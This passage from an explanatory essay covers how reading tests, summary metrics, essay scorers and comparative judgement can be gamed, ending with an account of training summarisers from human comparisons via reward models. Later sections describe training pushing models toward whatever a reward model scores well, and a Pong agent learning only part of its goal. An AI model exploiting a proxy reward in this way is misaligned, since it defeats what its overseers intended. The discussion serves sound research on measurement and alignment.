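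*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) gave students two parallel forms of the new test, with and without passages. It also found that students without the passages scored much better than chance, and it called more than 60% of the questions flawed. Sorrells and Britton explain the reasoning behind similar work from 1995. Without the passage, students should choose the wrong answers at least as often as the right one, but on more than 60% of the questions they favoured the right one. "Flawed" is a strong word for this, because a question can give away part of its answer and still be much easier for someone who has read the passage.

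Students can answer the library question without reading the passage. Options (A) and (B) both mention a council that delayed closing a library, so the passage is probably about that. Option (C) is only a detail, and (D) sounds like a slogan. If the next question is why the writer mentions the missing savings, (A) becomes the obvious choice.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, then asked how they had chosen their answers. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. These strategies also worked better than the others.

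Viadero's *Testing Column* (*Education Week*, 1994) gives more of the results. The 350 students did better than chance but worse than 10,000 others who had taken the new test with the passages in trials. On individual questions, the two groups' shares of correct answers differed by up to 21 percentage points. That seems small for a passage that is supposed to be essential, but Powers and Wilson had recruited verbally able students. If the comparison group was more mixed, the gap understates how much the passage helps. Half the participants thought skipping the passage might be worthwhile when time was short, though most recommended reading it.

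#### The replies

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, who worked at ETS, defended the test with a statistical argument in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They tried to predict the difficulty of reading questions from 65 features, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. Sorrells and Britton report that eight features were significant predictors. Seven involved the passage, either alone or through its overlap with the answer options, and only one concerned the question alone. If students had ignored the passages, features of the passages shouldn't have affected how hard the questions were. An earlier study, *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, supports this with its finding that difficulty depended on whether the relevant main idea came early in the text or in the middle.

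Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, offered an explanation for how students guess correctly without the passage. Students guessed better when they could see more of the questions about a missing passage, because they could pool information across them. Scores with and without the passage also became more closely related. Freedle and Kostin argued that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so reconstructing a passage from its questions uses some of the same skills as reading it. They concluded that the SAT reading test is probably consistent with a valid one.

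Shared clues can't explain everything, though. FairTest describes a 1991 experiment in which Katz's group gave students questions without passages, in a partly random order that made clues harder to combine. These students still scored above chance, and they did not do significantly worse than students who saw the questions in the usual order. Other aids may have helped them, such as how plausible an option seemed in general or knowledge that students share with test writers.

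Katz and his colleagues also disputed the statistics. Their 1995 reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, objected to the claim that they had exaggerated the role of factors other than the passage. A regression like Freedle and Kostin's has trouble separating the effects of the passage from those of the questions, because a passage on an abstract subject is likely to come with abstract questions. Katz and Lautenschlager (2001) separated them by experiment in *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*. They found that factors that operate without the passage accounted for up to three quarters of the systematic variation in difficulty between questions, and more than half of the total variation.

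Both sides may be partly right. A student who doesn't know the word "reprieve" will struggle with a question that contains it, with or without the passage, but that difficulty still has something to do with reading. Explaining why some questions are harder than others also doesn't establish what students do when they take the test normally.

In *Using Working Memory Theory to Investigate the Construct Validity of Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Tests Such as the SAT*, Daneman and Hannon (2001) investigated whether such tests measure comprehension. They used working memory span, which measures how much people can keep in mind while processing something else and is related to how well they understand what they read. They compared how well it predicted SAT performance when people used different strategies, some relying more on the questions and some more on the passages. They concluded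 that the test does draw on comprehension as long as people read at least part of the passages.

This is the better defence of the SAT, since most students read at least part of the passages. But each score still depends only partly on reading, so two students with the same score may have read different amounts.

### What shorter passages changed

The paper SAT had nine reading passages of 400 to 750 words, each with several questions. The digital SAT, which American students began taking in spring 2024, has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words, each with one question. The 34-word library passage would be long enough for the digital test.

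Having one question per passage removes the clues that Powers and Wilson's students relied on most, because no other question covers the same text. Clues within the answer options remain, and the test can no longer measure whether a student has followed an argument over several hundred words.

Critics in the national press called the new format less demanding, and the College Board responded with the two studies that Patterson and colleagues describe. One looked at about 90,000 students who took the paper test in autumn 2023 and the digital test the next spring. Their reading and writing scores on the two tests correlated at 0.87. Among nearly 100,000 students who, a year earlier, had taken the paper test twice, the correlation was 0.89. In the other study, 367 students answered matched questions on longer and shorter versions of the same passages, averaging 5.89 out of 8 on the longer versions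 and 5.43 on the shorter ones.

The experiment is decent evidence that short passages don't make the questions easier, though the students had an average of two and a half minutes per question, compared with 71 seconds on the real test. The extra time probably helps most with long passages. Only 24 of the students had low previous scores, and they did do better on the shorter passages in literature.

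The correlations are weaker evidence about difficulty. A correlation depends on whether students keep their relative positions, so it would stay the same if the new format raised everyone's score by 50 points. It also can't establish that the two formats require the same skill, because scores on two different skills can be closely correlated if the same students tend to have both.

The College Board has also examined how students reach their answers. *The Cognitively Complex Thinking Required by Select Digital SAT Suite Questions* (Patterson, 2024) describes a study in which 26 students thought aloud while working through 20 reading and writing questions. For each question, researchers counted the students who answered correctly without displaying all the reasoning it was meant to require. A question passed if there were five or fewer such students, and all 20 passed.

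Checking students' reasoning as well as their answers is a good idea, but the threshold is lenient for harder questions. If ten students got a question right, the question would pass even if five of them had shown no sign of the intended reasoning. Students may also read more carefully when an interviewer is listening. Neither College Board study tested students without the passages, so neither can show how well students can still answer the questions without reading them.

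### Coaching and score inflation

Students who know what a test rewards can practise it. FairTest lists several studies of SAT coaching. One of them, a 1981 investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, found gains of about 50 points among coached students. A 1990 review by Becker found that coaching generally raised scores, but that published studies sponsored by ETS reported much smaller effects than others did. According to a 1988 study of a programme for gifted students, the main purpose of such coaching was to learn the test's structure and how to respond effectively, rather than any subject.

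Some coaching probably raises scores by improving reading. Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that comes without any improvement in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell described in the 1970s, holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. It closely resembles Goodhart's law but puts more emphasis on the damage to the activity. For example, a school under pressure to raise test scores may replace lessons with test practice, and its pupils may end up with higher scores but a worse education.

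To detect inflated test scores, researchers need a second test of the same ability that pupils haven't been coached for. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test and used the results to reward or penalise schools. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared the gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no such consequences. Between 1992 and 1994, average reading scores among nine- and ten-year-olds rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 77th percentile. On the national test, Kentucky's reading scores hardly changed.

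The two tests covered somewhat different material, so part of the gap could reflect real learning that the national test missed. But any reasonable reading test should have shown an improvement that large in general reading ability. The Kentucky test also relied heavily on written answers, so getting rid of multiple choice doesn't prevent score inflation.

### The same faults in tests for machines

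Kaushik and Lipton ran a version of the missing-passage experiment on reading programs in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They trained models on five popular sets of reading questions, withholding either the passage or the question. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set built around short artificial stories, models that never saw the question still gave the right answer more than half the time. Another set supplied 20 sentences from a children's book, but models did about as well with only the last sentence. SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, seemed better constructed.

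SQuAD had a different weakness. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not change the answer. For the question "Until when did the council delay closing Hill Street library?", the added sentence could be "The school board delayed closing Mill Street pool until August." Few people would answer "August", but the average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%. Many of them had evidently been taking their answers from a sentence that resembled the question. Because they were using the passage, withholding it would not have exposed this fault.

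The models in both studies are long obsolete. A modern language model's good score without the passage is harder to interpret, because the passage or even the answers may have been in its training data. The SAT has a milder version of this problem, since, as Sorrells and Britton note, a student who already knows enough about the subject may not need to read the text.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that such faults arise because researchers collected questions that seemed difficult, from exams or paid writers, without first deciding what a reader ought to understand. They compare this to training as a sprinter by doing whatever exercises in the gym look hard. For stories, they propose that a reader should know where and when things happen, what causes them and why the characters act as they do. A leading system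 of the time did badly on questions they wrote to cover these points.

For the library passage, their scheme would include a question about why the council delayed the closure. The passage says only that the vote came after residents collected signatures. A good reader would infer that the signatures probably influenced the council, and would also notice that the passage doesn't say so. A question about the date wouldn't test this. But the list of four topics is a choice about what matters, and it suits stories better than budgets. The finance officer would want a question about money. Defining comprehension first is still an improvement because it makes the choice explicit and lets people argue about it, even if they never agree.

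Sorrells and Britton had tried something similar with people, starting from the idea that understanding a text means grasping how its concepts are related. In their test, readers rate how closely pairs of terms from a passage are connected, and the score depends on how well these ratings match those of experts. For the library passage, a reader might rate "signatures" and "delay" as closely related, and "signatures" and "savings" as less so. The test requires many ratings, since n terms make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 105 pairs for 15 terms.

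In one study, 347 Air Force recruits took a new comprehension test on 16 passages. The test was about as reliable as the multiple-choice questions (0.63 against 0.68) and better predicted the recruits' grades at technical school, but the two seemed to measure much the same thing. The experts also differed in their ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.75 on the military passages and 0.62 on the SAT ones. So even a test based on a theory of comprehension has to use someone's reading of the passage as its standard.

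#### Longer texts

Some newer tests for machines use whole stories and books, which makes it harder to find an answer by matching the question to a single sentence. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) has multiple-choice questions on texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers also gave the questions to people who had too little time to read the whole text, and they could answer only about half. This check builds something close to the missing-passage experiment into the test's design. People who read the whole text scored 93.5%, while the best model in the original study scored 55.4%. By 2024, *RAPTOR*, a system that finds relevant parts of a text and passes them to GPT-4, had reached 82.6%.

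*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on entire novels. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 recent novels, each pair containing a true claim and a false one that differed only slightly. Using recent books reduced the chance that a model had learned about them in training. A model had to judge both claims correctly to get credit, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o did best, at 55.8%, on a task that readers of the books found easy. The models' explanations were often inaccurate even when their answers were right. The College Board was looking for the same problem when it asked students to think aloud.

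Developers have since replaced these models too, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to how well 2026 models read a novel. A higher score today could come from better reading, or from training on material that discusses these books, which are no longer new.

### Testing reading by asking for a summary

An examiner can have pupils write a summary themselves instead of choosing from supplied answers. Madnani, Burstein and colleagues (2013) describe such a task at ETS in *Automated Scoring of a Summary Writing Task Designed to Measure Reading Comprehension*. They argue that a skilled reader builds a coherent mental model of a text, and that writing a brief summary is better evidence of this model than answering multiple-choice questions.

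In one version, pupils read three paragraphs about how people in the Neolithic Age began to build permanent houses. The instructions asked for four sentences, one about the whole passage and one about each paragraph. Pupils could look back at the passage while writing, and they lost no marks for spelling or grammar. A human rater then gave each summary a score from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the summary has to show |
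|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent grasp of the whole and of all three paragraphs, no copied run of three or more words, no inaccuracies |
| 3 | Good grasp of the whole and at least two paragraphs, no more than one inaccuracy |
| 2 | Two or three paragraphs but not the whole, with no more than one inaccuracy, or the whole but none of the paragraphs |
| 1 | One paragraph only, or nothing but copied text |
| 0 | Off topic, or no understanding |

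Pupils know from the instructions that every paragraph counts equally, which settles much of what summarisers usually disagree about. The rater still has to decide what the main point of each paragraph is and whether a pupil's grasp of the whole is "good" or "excellent". Under the rubric, a single false claim rules out the top score, even if everything else is right.

Marking summaries by hand, like marking essays, is slow and expensive, so Madnani and colleagues built a program to predict the rater's scores. They used 2,695 summaries that pupils in grades 6, 7 and 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) had written of two passages. The program combined eight measurements. Several counted words copied from the passage, and others included the number of sentences and of connecting words. It also used ROUGE, with a randomly chosen top-scoring summary as the reference.

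The program gave the same score as the rater for 65% of the summaries of one passage and 52% of the summaries of the other. Always giving the most common score would have matched the rater 51% and 32% of the time. The program was within one point of the rater for 97% and 93% of the summaries, compared with 90% and 77% for always giving the most common score. Because only one person rated each summary, the researchers couldn't compare the program's agreement with the agreement between two people.

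These results are respectable for a preliminary system, but they depend on pupils not knowing how it works. None of the eight measurements checks whether a claim is true, although the rubric requires accuracy. A pupil who wrote that people moved out of houses and into caves might lose no marks. The measure of coherence counts words such as connectives, so a pupil could presumably raise it by adding more of them. To judge whether the first sentence covers the whole passage, the program mainly counts how many passage sentences it borrows at least two consecutive words from. Good summaries may tend to have these features, but a pupil can produce them without understanding the passage.

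### How far the analogy with tests holds

Reading tests and summary metrics both measure a sign that is easier to check than the ability or quality it stands for, which nobody can fully define. Both work better when the people being assessed aren't trying to produce the sign for its own sake. Decades of research have led to useful reading tests but no agreement on what comprehension is.

An answer on a reading comprehension test is useful only for judging the pupil's skill, so a lucky guess misleads the examiner. A summary, however, is usually the product someone wants, and a good one is useful to the reader even if a program wrote it by luck.

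Whether a summary should copy the source's wording depends on what the summary is for. The *GUMSum* guidelines tell writers to avoid synonyms for the source's words, because this keeps a summary easy to verify. The ETS rubric gives a summary made up entirely of copied text 1 out of 4, because a pupil can copy without understanding. The *GUMSum*-style sentence about the library, which takes nearly all its wording from the passage, would be useful to a resident but poor evidence that its writer understood the passage.

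Because of this difference, researchers can evaluate a summary by watching what happens when people use it, as in the finance officer's test, without a theory of how the program produced it. An examiner who wants to know how a pupil will read next year cannot yet observe that reading.

Training removes much of that advantage, because the metric that replaces her is open to the same faults as a test and comes under much greater pressure. A student may take the SAT a few times, with different questions each time, and learns little about which habits raised the score. OpenAI's 2020 summariser got all its million scores from the same reward model, and training adjusted it towards whatever scored well. A student also usually has other reasons to learn to read, while the reward is the only guide in that part of training. A fifty-point gain from a coaching course is therefore a poor estimate of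 how far training can push a metric away from what it was meant to measure.

Score inflation came to light in Kentucky because pupils also took a test that their schools had no reason to coach them for. A developer can do the same by keeping one measure out of training and checking whether it rises along with the others. Human labellers provided such a measure in OpenAI's experiment with ROUGE.

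## Judging writing by comparison

OpenAI's labellers could tell when optimising for ROUGE had started to make the summaries worse, even though they had no formula for a good one. Teachers use the same ability to judge that one essay is better than another. Examiners can turn these judgements into scores without first writing down what makes an essay good.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

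Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much human knowledge is like this. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even be entirely wrong about how she does it. People recognise a friend at a glance, though almost any description they gave would fit millions of others. Even when the British police of the time had witnesses build a composite picture from a file of 550 facial features, the picture was only one clue among several.

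Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to a whole while relying on its parts. When we look at a face, we rely on the eyes and mouth without attending to them separately, and attending to them makes the face harder to see. Similarly, the meaning of "table" fades when we repeat the word twenty times while listening to its sound. Polanyi's better-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", is from his 1967 book *The Tacit Dimension*. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* connects the idea with his interest in connoisseurship.

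He thought analysis had some use. Studying a skilled person's movements can identify some parts of the skill and help with training, but the list of parts is always incomplete, and the learner still has to discover how they fit together. Medical students can learn symptoms from a textbook but need practice with patients to recognise a disease. Even when a teacher defines something by pointing at examples, the learner has to work out what the examples have in common.

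Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that criteria chosen in advance can't fully determine a grade. Any list includes only some of the possible criteria, so an essay may have a strength or fault that the list leaves out. Criteria also overlap, so a muddled argument can lose marks for both organisation and clarity.

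A total score can also differ from a marker's overall judgement of an essay. Suppose two essays each get 4 out of 5 for organisation, evidence and style. A teacher may still think one is much better, because its evidence answers the question and the other's doesn't quite. Adding a criterion for relevance would separate these two essays, but the teacher would still have to judge what is relevant, and the next pair might differ in some other way.

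A standard that nobody can state may be no more than habit or prejudice, and some of Polanyi's own evidence supports this worry. In one experiment he cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked. They had learned a real pattern without being able to state it, but the experimenters had chosen that pattern arbitrarily. In another experiment, a picture of a smiling face, shown too briefly to identify, made unsmiling faces look slightly smiling afterwards.

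A marker could pick up a preference for prose that suggests a certain background, or for the sort of essay she wrote at school, and mistake it for a judgment of quality. Written criteria can be biased too, but people can read them and object.

### From handwriting to school essays

In comparative judgement, people decide which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model combines many of these decisions into a scale. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs trace its history in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022). Early psychologists used paired comparisons to study how people perceive physical things. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed that the same method could produce a scale for qualities with no physical measure, and he applied it to the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes.

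Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, brought the method into educational assessment in England and argued that it should replace marking. A teacher reads two pupils' essays, chooses the better one and goes on to another pair. A harsh marker might give both essays low marks but can still choose the better one, so differences in severity cancel out. Judges also don't have to follow somebody else's account of good writing. Pollitt saw no more valid way to assess creativity than asking people which of two pieces shows more of it.

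Kelly and colleagues think this case is incomplete. Supporters often quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgements are comparisons, but they usually leave out his next point, that such judgements are "little better than ordinal". He meant that people can rank things but are poor at judging how far apart they are. Thurstone worked with short statements and handwriting samples, which people can take in almost at once, but a judge comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard of what a good essay looks like.

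### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to combine the decisions is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Comparative judgement in education research* explains that the model turns many decisions about which of two texts is "the better writing" into a single score for each text.

Give each text a positive number, its strength, and suppose that the odds of X beating Y equal X's strength divided by Y's. Then

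P(X beats Y) = strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

Now let each text's score, s, be the natural logarithm of its strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by X's strength gives

P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as X's lead grows. Adding 5 to every score would not change it, because the difference would stay the same.

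Suppose X beats Y in three of four comparisons, and Y beats Z in three of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so each gap is ln 3. The gap between X and Z is ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, which means odds of 9 to 1. X should therefore beat Z nine times in ten, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's own model, which uses the normal distribution, gives almost the same answer, 91%.

The example treats three in four as the true rate, but four comparisons are too few to establish that. If X and Y were equally good, X would still win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. With real data, a program looks for the scores that make all the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over every comparison. Each result can affect the scores of texts outside that comparison, because the texts are linked through shared opponents.

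The model assumes that all judges choose using the same scale and with the same degree of randomness. Comparing X with Z directly would test this. If X won only half of a long series of these comparisons, no set of scores could fit all three results.

### How reliable the scores are

Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences and not chance:

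reliability = (variance of the scores − average error variance) ÷ variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 5 and the average error variance is 1, the reliability is 0.8. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises between 1998 and 2015, in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Marking essays with a rubric (a written list of criteria) is generally less reliable.

Scores become more reliable as each piece is compared more often. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments and concluded that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research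 tool*, examined 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also recommended aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

Some of the advantage over marking comes from having many people read each essay, when a marked essay may get only one or two readers. The extra reading takes time, even when each decision is quick. In one study, five science teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short answers but only three hours to mark them.

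#### Adaptive pairing

Comparing a very good essay with a very bad one reveals little, because the result is predictable. Pollitt's refinement of the method, adaptive comparative judgement, uses earlier results to pair essays of similar quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the adaptive pairing itself can inflate the reported reliability. Even random data could produce values above 0.8. An example in which judges toss a coin for every decision shows how this might happen. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the program then pairs them with other lucky winners. An essay that wins half of these later comparisons keeps its high score, because its opponents have high scores too. It is rarely compared with the lowest-scoring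 essays, which might have shown that its early wins were luck. The scores spread out, and the formula treats the spread as real differences in quality.

The finding started a long dispute. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes how the team running the software modified the algorithm in response. High reliabilities from older adaptive studies are hard to interpret, but the finding doesn't discredit comparison itself, since researchers can choose pairs without using earlier results.

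### When judges want different things

Reliability measures whether the judges' choices produce a stable order, but that order can still reflect the wrong qualities. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which pupils and teachers separately compared reports on a chemistry experiment. The pupils cared more about recalling facts, and the teachers about scientific explanation. Both groups' scales were reliable, at 0.893 for the pupils and 0.874 for the teachers.

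Deciding whose view should count is harder when both groups of judges have a fair claim than it is in a chemistry lesson. For example, one true summary of the library passage might be about the library staying open, and another about the missing money. If 60% of the judges are residents who always choose the first, and 40% are finance officers who always choose the second, the first wins 60% of the time, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Judges who all found the two nearly equal but leaned slightly towards the first could produce the same gap, so you can't tell from the score whether the judges were unsure or divided.

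With three groups of equal size, a single scale can give wrong predictions for every pair. Suppose one group ranks three summaries in the order X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. The model gives all three the same score, so it predicts that each will win half its comparisons with each of the others.

Organisers can remove "misfits", judges whose choices differ markedly from what the model predicts. This makes sense for judges who clicked at random, but Kelly and colleagues point out that the method's supporters usually explain misfits as people with a different idea of quality, while also claiming that the method's strength is combining different experts' views. If misfits do have a different idea of quality, removing the finance officers would improve the fit by discarding the information that they wanted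 something else.

The choice of judges matters even when no judges are removed. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had crowdsourced judges, members of a volunteer community and trained raters judge the same 25 argumentative essays by people writing in English as a second language. The judges' comments suggested that the scales produced from each group's judgments were not equally valid measures of the essays.

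#### A trial with law examinations

Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, tried adaptive comparison on 107 examination papers from two law courses at a Norwegian university. Nine examiners made 90 comparisons each, so each paper was compared about 15 times on average. Reliability was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law, though the adaptive pairing may have raised both figures. After the course coordinators turned the rankings into grades, more than 90% of papers were within one grade of their original mark, but fewer than half had exactly the same grade.

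In six cases the two methods differed by two grades or more, and two experts reread each of these papers. One tax paper had risen from a C to an A. It had a very clear structure, but the experts found its legal reasoning superficial and gave it a strong D and a weak C. An examiner then looked for patterns among the papers whose grades differed by one. Of the 25 that did worse under comparison, 17 were hard to read, and 16 of the 26 that did better had an accessible structure.

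One person made these last ratings, and a single examiner had given each original grade, so neither is a reliable standard. But the explanation fits how fast some examiners worked. Two climate law examiners typically took 18 to 24 seconds per decision. The answers were 1,000 to 3,000 words long, so even the shortest pair would have to be read at 5,000 words a minute to finish in 24 seconds. These examiners saw each paper about three times on average and might have remembered some, but they can't have read every paper properly. Several examiners admitted that presentation had influenced them more than they intended.

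If all the examiners skim and notice headings and clear paragraphs, they will agree with one another. That agreement raises the ranking's reliability without making it a better measure of legal reasoning.

### Scoring essays by counting features

Automated essay scoring replaces the judge's decision on each essay with measurements. Ellis Page, an American researcher, began building an essay-scoring program in the 1960s. He called the qualities he cared about, such as fluency, "trins", short for intrinsic, and the countable features that stood in for them "proxes". Later programs, such as the e-rater system from ETS, used features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and signs of organisation.

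In its simplest form, such a program calculates

score = constant + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

and sets the weights so that the results match human marks on a set of essays as closely as possible. It can then mark a new essay in a moment. The Bradley–Terry model can't do this, because it scores only texts that people have already compared. OpenAI's reward model filled that gap for summaries.

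In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner tested nine essay-marking programs on about 22,000 school essays from eight writing tasks. They reported that the programs agreed with human marks about as closely as two human markers agreed with each other. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that too much of this agreement came from counting words.

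Essay length predicts marks, which makes it a tempting feature for a scoring program. In a timed examination, a pupil with more to say usually writes more, and human markers tend to give longer essays higher marks. A program can therefore agree with them on ordinary essays even if it gives length far more weight than a careful reader would. That agreement can fail when somebody adds words just to raise the score. The ETS program that scored pupils' summaries had a similar weakness.

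Perelman demonstrated the problem in 2014 with the BABEL generator, which he built with students from MIT and Harvard. Given up to three keywords, it produces an essay of long, grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words and connectives. A made-up example in the same style is "The library, moreover, has always been a precarious petition of humanity, and will undoubtedly remain so." One commercial scoring program gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

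The BABEL example doesn't show how often pupils cheat, and few could write like BABEL in an examination room. Some important tests also have a person read every essay. ETS researchers later developed a way to detect BABEL's output, but detecting one kind of nonsense doesn't change how a program scores other essays. Programs based on language models no longer need a fixed list of features, but high agreement with human scorers on honest essays is weak evidence of how any program will score essays written to exploit it.

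### What a choice reveals, and what it leaves out

A judge who prefers Candidate A to Candidate B has decided that B's invented fire matters more than everything B gets right. She didn't have to say in advance how many marks a false cause should lose, or how that compares with leaving out the name of the street. Someone writing a scoring rule has to settle such trade-offs beforehand, for texts nobody has seen, while she only has to compare the two texts in front of her. Scores based on many such comparisons can contain information about quality that a stated rule lacks, because they reflect weights that no judge wrote down and perhaps none could have.

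But the model receives only the result that A won. A is true and B is false, but A is also shorter and mentions the residents, and any of these differences could have decided the comparison. To find out which did, researchers would need pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the reference summary and Candidate B, where "petition" becomes "fire". They can construct such pairs for a sentence, but hardly for a whole essay, because changing the argument also changes the structure and style. In the law trial, the rankings did not show that clear structure was helping weak papers, and Egelandsdal and Færstad found this out only by having people reread the papers.

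Asking judges for their reasons helps, as it did with the second-language essays, but the reasons may be wrong. The people in Polanyi's example knew when to expect a shock but still named the wrong syllables. An examiner might sincerely say she liked a paper for its argument when she actually liked it for its headings.

This matters most to students who do badly. If a school-leaver misses a university place because of an essay marked against written criteria, she can ask which ones it failed to meet. If the essay was judged by comparison, the examiners can show her only which essays beat hers. Pollitt proposes sending disputed work for more comparisons. That could correct an unlucky result, but as Kelly and colleagues reply, it wouldn't guarantee that the new judges were choosing for the right reasons.

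## Training a summariser on human comparisons

OpenAI's 2020 summariser learned from a reward model, which uses people's past comparisons to score new texts. Researchers had first tested the approach on simulated robots and video games.

### A backflip from 900 choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach programs behaviour that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate. One of their test cases was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which learned the backflip that Brian Christian later described. The training ran as a loop:

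1. A control program moves the robot, at first more or less at random, and records the result.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better attempt at a backflip. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A reward predictor scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. It adjusts them so that the totals predict the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model.
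4. The control program trains to earn a higher predicted score, which produces new clips for step 2.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, using an interface for comparing groups of clips.

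People can write a suitable reward for a backflip by hand, although Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trained Hopper with a hand-coded reward, credited to Christiano's team, that rises with the number of backflips in a given time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used a hand-engineered reward from the same team to simulate a person's choices. The experiment by Christiano's team therefore shows that people can teach a backflip without a formula, not that no formula exists. It was also an easy case for agreement, since the researchers made the comparisons themselves and presumably had much the same backflip in mind.

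In other experiments, a robot called Ant learned better from contractors' judgements of clips than from simulated choices based on the task's official score. The researchers think this was because their written instructions had asked the contractors to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When a simulated judge gave all its feedback at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became very long. The predictor had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and training then pushed the program towards that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changes.

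### The summariser, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on Reddit posts and the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries the posters had added. From about three million posts, they kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on quality. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The researchers defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible in their own judgement. A good summary had to convey the post faithfully to someone who would read only the summary. Like the *GUMSum* guidelines, this definition specifies what the summary is for but not who will read it.

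The researchers started with a language model trained on a large amount of internet text and then trained to imitate the Reddit summaries. They paired summaries from this model, later versions of it and the human writers, and asked labellers to choose the better of each pair. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, most judged by only one person.

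#### The reward model's loss

The reward model began as a copy of the imitation model, with an added component that outputs a single number, the score r, for a post and its summary. For each comparison,

loss = −log P(preferred summary wins)

where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with r as each summary's score.

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so it predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. If the labeller prefers the first, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, and confident wrong predictions raise that average the most.

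The researchers set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. On that scale, a summary that scores 2.0 should win 88% of comparisons with a human-written summary that scores zero.

#### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The model that writes the summaries is called the policy. It trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring choices more probable, much as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE. Here the score for each summary came from the reward model. To stop the policy from doing whatever raised that score, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

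reward = r − β × log(P(new) ÷ P(old))

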